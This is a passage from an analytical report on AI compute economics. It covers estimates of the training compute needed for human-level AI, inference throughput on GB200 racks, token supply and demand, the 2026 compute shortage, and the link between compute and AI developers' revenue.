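Another approach is to extrapolate the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a person. Suppose Astra can do 40-hour tasks, and human-level work means 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year. The horizon then has to grow 50-fold. The compute required depends on which of the report's earlier estimates is used to relate compute to the time horizon.

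A third approach estimates when a model's text would become impossible to tell from an expert's. The reducible loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones, so a lower loss means a perfect judge would need more text to spot the difference. At the 10 GW model's loss of 0.0288, such a judge would need about 100 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1. For a 10,000-token document to pass, the reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.0003.

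| Method | Training compute needed |
|---|---:|
| One human life | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Time horizon, with compute causing all of METR's trend | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Time horizon, at the rate of the Llama models | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Time horizon, with errors per step falling like reducible loss | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| A 10,000-token document that a perfect judge can't identify | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

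All the estimates based on current models assume that methods won't improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed would fall 243-fold in five years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would fall 100,000-fold. The second-to-last row also sets too strict a standard, because a model can do an expert's job without copying the expert's exact wording, and real readers are far from perfect judges.

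The time-horizon estimates may be too low for a different reason. A 2,000-hour horizon is far beyond what METR can measure reliably, and most jobs are less clearly defined than its tasks. A person in a new job also learns from colleagues and mistakes over a year. If a model can't do that, a larger training run may not make up for it.

These estimates differ too much for a developer to choose a cluster size from them. Of those based on time horizons, the lowest is less than twice the size of the 10 GW run, and the next lowest is nearly 400 times as large as that run.

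## Counting what chips do after training

Five times as many chips can generate about five times as many answers from the same model, but a similar increase in the chips used for training cuts the reducible loss by only about a quarter. The benefit of a build-out therefore depends heavily on how many of its chips serve users. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

A developer can use more serving capacity to answer more people, let the model think for longer, or run a larger model, but these uses must share the same chips. In the worked example, the fleet grows 5.3-fold with the same mix of chips. If the developer trains a new model with the best split between size and data, its size and the arithmetic it needs per token will both be about 2.35 times the old model's. The table assumes the share of chips used for serving stays the same.

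| What the developer offers at 10 GW | Tokens, compared with 1.9 GW | Answers, compared with 1.9 GW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model, answers of the same length | 5.3 times | 5.3 times |
| Same model, answers three times as long | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Larger model, answers of the same length | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Larger model, answers three times as long | 2.3 times | 0.75 times |

In the last row, the developer has five times as many chips as before but can answer fewer questions. Although each answer should be better, customers who only wanted more answers of the same quality will find the service more crowded.

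### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. The estimate uses Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It starts with one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s answering requests that each have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

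The model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so each time the chips fetch the weights from memory, they use them on thousands of tokens. This makes arithmetic the bottleneck. The rack needs about 1 millisecond to process each user's prompt.

When the model generates text, the chips have to read the weights from memory again for every token, as they do during RL. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and reading them 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for that answer takes only about half a millisecond, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

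Developers get around this by answering many users together, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. Every user still adds some work for the memory, since the chips also have to reread a stored record of that user's conversation. While the chips wait for memory to write one group's answers, they can do the arithmetic for reading the next group's prompts. The time to serve *B* users is then the larger of two numbers, in milliseconds:

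- arithmetic: 1.5 × *B*
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × *B*

| Users served together | Time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 5,000 | 7.50 s | 667,000 | 133 |

Up to 869 users, the rack can take on more people with only a small loss of speed. After that, arithmetic is the bottleneck and total output stops growing, so every extra user slows down the others. The developer then needs another rack to serve more people at the same speed, which is why returns are close to proportional once a fleet is busy.

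Real racks are slower than these formulas predict. Epoch compared its calculation with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, recovers some of the lost speed. Taking all of this into account, Epoch estimated about 400,000 tokens per second for each GB200 rack.

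### How many tokens the chips can supply

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens per second, they could produce:

| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second |
|---:|---:|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
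| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion |

Making a prompt 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold. The model compares each token of the prompt with the tokens before it, so doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples that part of the arithmetic. This matters because AI agents use long prompts. A coding agent typically sends about 25,000 tokens with each request, and the total can reach several hundred thousand in a long session.

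These racks hold roughly 8 million H100e, close to the 9.2 million in the worked example at 10 GW. If the developer used half its fleet for serving, and its chips served models as well as GB200s and GB300s do, it could generate about 0.3 to 11 billion tokens per second.

Epoch AI expected the world's inference capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size. Li's later *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI *Data Insights*, November 2026) found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

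The higher figure comes from an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Unlike H100e, it counts memory and the links between chips, which have also improved in newer hardware. Growth in H100e can therefore understate how many more users a fleet can serve. If new chips do twice the work per watt, as in one version of the worked example, raw compute grows 9.5-fold and capacity for agents could grow by more.

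### How many tokens people want

Demand is much harder to measure than supply, because companies rarely publish how many tokens they process, and the totals they do publish usually mix input with output. Epoch tried several indirect estimates. The first two rows assume eight input tokens for every output token.

| Source of demand | Output tokens per second |
|---|---:|
| Google's products | 0.13 billion |
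| All AI providers | about 0.56 billion |
| Every software engineer who uses AI daily, at the rate of Meta's staff | 0.2 billion |
| The same engineers, at the spending limit some Apple engineers have | 4 billion |

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch multiplied both per-person token figures by about 14 million, its estimate of how many software engineers use AI every day. The Apple figure is a limit, so average use is probably well below it. Few employers are as rich as Apple or Meta.

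The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year. If demand grows tenfold and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. The date at which demand overtakes supply depends almost entirely on the starting point:

- With 0.56 billion tokens of demand and 20 billion of supply, it would take more than three years.
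- With 4 billion of demand and 6 billion of supply, it would take about five months.
- With 4 billion of demand and 0.5 billion of supply, demand is already eight times too high.

The growth rate is uncertain too. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these tokens come from small models, and a short search summary takes far less computation than an answer from a trillion-parameter model. Prices also fell, which encouraged people to use more. If most of the growth came from small models, demand for computation grew much less than tenfold.

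Supply is also lower than the totals because Epoch's calculation assumes every GB200 and GB300 is used for serving, and developers need many of them for research. Researchers have also become heavy users of finished models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace would multiply it 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't last long, but even a few more doublings could take a noticeable number of chips away from customers.

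### The shortage of 2026

Heavy users of Anthropic's Claude noticed the shortage in late March 2026, when some reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic had told subscribers they would reach these limits faster at busy times. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks before the complaints, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had said a default setting for the model's thinking had been lowered.

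OpenAI began closing Sora, its video-generation service, while the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex each week rose to four million. Generating video takes a lot of computation, so closing Sora left more chips for other products, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons to close it.

GPU rental prices also rose by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although this hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it had spent on compute in all of 2025. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described effects on other companies' access to GPUs and on cloud prices as memory and packaging shortages grew.

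Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that flat-rate subscriptions made the problem worse because someone who uses a chatbot ten times as heavily costs its developer about ten times as much, whereas sending ten times as many emails costs an email provider hardly anything extra. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the developer needs about a hundred times the compute. Developers could have raised prices until demand fell, but Heim thought they preferred usage limits, which let everyone keep some access.

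AI developers can't easily avoid shortages by ordering more chips in advance, because unused data centres are ruinously expensive and nobody can forecast demand precisely. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that certain AI startups may have committed to more servers than they needed. The shortage was therefore partly due to who held the contracts, since one developer can be short of chips while another has idle ones.

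### A better model without enough chips to run it

Suppose a developer's serving chips are 80% busy when it finishes a model that needs 2.35 times as much computation per token as the old one. Moving all its users to the new model would require 188% of those chips. The spare 20% is enough to move only about 19% of its traffic, and the rest would have to stay on the old model.

The developer can delay the release until more chips arrive, offer the model only to customers on expensive plans, or charge enough per token that people save it for hard problems. For example, GPT-6 Astra's higher price per token gives customers a reason to use GPT-5.6 Sol for easy work. The developer could also release a smaller model distilled from the new one.

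Or it could put more users on each chip and accept slower answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks that show how much speed this costs:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, whole system | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token, at most, for 90% of requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
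| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 s |

The crowded system produces 61 times as many tokens, but each user gets them at a fifth of the speed. At 32 tokens per second, a 30,000-token answer takes almost 16 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes on the quieter system. Someone waiting at a screen might prefer an older model. The delay matters much less for an agent working overnight, so developers can move such jobs to quiet hours.

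More efficient models ease the shortage only if people don't use up the savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores to track the price of a token at constant quality. That price fell by about half in a year, but reasoning models used so many more tokens that the price of a completed task stopped falling.

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI reported a 13-fold yearly fall in a September 2026 headline, while Zhu's figure is about twofold. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's yearly rate by up to two-thirds but barely changed the ranking of the models.

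### Hundreds of millions of agents

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that over the next two years the industry could build enough chips to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once with the most capable models. An agent here is one session of a model running continuously. Li and Bye started from forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments from 2025 to 2027, because that memory limits how many AI chips companies can make. They converted the memory into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run.

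An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. The agents would therefore work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

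Hours are a poor measure of work, though. Agents can work faster than people, but they make mistakes that someone has to find, and an agent can run for 168 hours without producing anything useful. Such numbers are also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for companies like OpenAI was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, covering only tasks that AI could already do.

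Li and Bye also asked whether there would be enough paying customers for the compute. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Using only 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far, developers will have capacity they can't sell at those prices.

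Developers could still sell all of that capacity for $1 trillion if prices fell by 62% to 81%, so the chips wouldn't necessarily stand idle. Price falls of that size would not be unusual by the standards of the past few years, and customers would welcome them. Developers and their lenders would have a harder time, because each dollar of revenue would require several times as much capacity as it does at today's prices.

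### Whether there can be enough

If a billion office workers each used a million output tokens a day, as Meta's staff do, they would need about 12 billion tokens per second. The GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could supply half of that if prompts were 25,000 tokens long. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, there would be enough before the end of 2026. But Meta's staff will use more tokens if agents keep taking on longer jobs, so a fleet large enough for today's use may be too small a year later.

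Whether there are enough tokens also depends on their price. Developers can respond to a shortage by raising prices until the least valuable uses disappear, and if tokens become plentiful, prices fall and people find new uses for them. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make the largest models more expensive, so that they are used mainly for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller models. Because small models improve quickly, those users would still get better answers over time.

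The technology analyst Benedict Evans agrees that AI is short of capacity but thinks the shortage is temporary. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he writes that the shortage in the first half of 2026 came mostly from software development, a fairly small field. A consumer product that gained hundreds of millions of daily users would overwhelm today's data centres at any price. But companies are about to spend a trillion dollars or more on new data centres, and a new method could cut the computation per answer by 90%.

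Evans doubts that developers will be able to charge high prices once the shortage ends. Several companies have models of similar ability, built with mostly the same science and data, and customers can switch between them. Developers reportedly keep 40–50% of their revenue from serving models after paying for the servers, but that figure excludes the cost of training the next model. Evans argues that no developer will gain lasting control over prices unless something changes, such as one company pulling far ahead or training costs driving most of the others out.

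His closest comparison is mobile data. Over 20 years, traffic on mobile networks grew by several orders of magnitude, and network operators now earn about a trillion dollars a year. Yet their share prices stayed flat, because other companies made the profits by building services on top of the networks. The same could happen to companies that sell tokens. If a developer sells ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, its revenue only doubles, even though its customers get ten times the service.

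Li and Bye's predictions about agents and Evans's prediction of thin margins could therefore both come true, in which case the build-out would benefit users but disappoint investors. The main disagreement is over how much extra use a lower price brings. If a 10% cut in price increases use by more than about 11%, revenue rises. Programmers have responded roughly like that so far, but nobody knows whether accountants or shoppers will.

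If demand keeps growing fast, the wider economy may limit how much compute companies can add. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry's spending more than doubled every year. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

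### Why compute and revenue rise together

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew almost in proportion to its compute capacity, measured in gigawatts. The same pattern would appear if revenue caused the growth in compute, so it doesn't establish that expanding 5.3-fold, from 1.9 GW to 10 GW, would multiply revenue by the same factor.

More chips raise revenue when a developer is turning customers away. The usage limits of 2026 are good evidence that Anthropic was doing this, so extra capacity would probably have earned it money almost immediately. The effect ends when the developer can serve everyone willing to pay its prices.

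Revenue also pays for chips, and makes investors and lenders willing to pay for more. Anthropic's recent growth fits this direction, from revenue to chips, better than the reverse. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its power was probably about 1.4 GW at the start of the year, and outside forecasts put it at 5 to 6 GW by the end. If power grew at a steady rate, it rose only about 1.4-fold in the first quarter, while revenue rose 3.3-fold. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute then reportedly doubled, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

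A better model can increase both a developer's revenue and the number of chips it uses. When a model learns to finish programming jobs that its predecessor couldn't, customers pay more and use more tokens, and the developer rents more chips to keep up. In that case, adding the chips without the better model would have brought in much less money. Developers also sign contracts years ahead, so the size of a fleet partly reflects the revenue the developer expected when it signed.

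OpenAI's record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it consists of only three year-end figures from a period when every part of the company was growing. A delay in chip deliveries would be more informative if its cause was unrelated to demand, such as a late gas permit. If the developer's revenue then fell short of its forecast by about the same proportion as its compute, a shortage of chips was probably limiting revenue. If revenue kept growing on schedule, the developer had more capacity than it needed or found a way to earn more from each chip.
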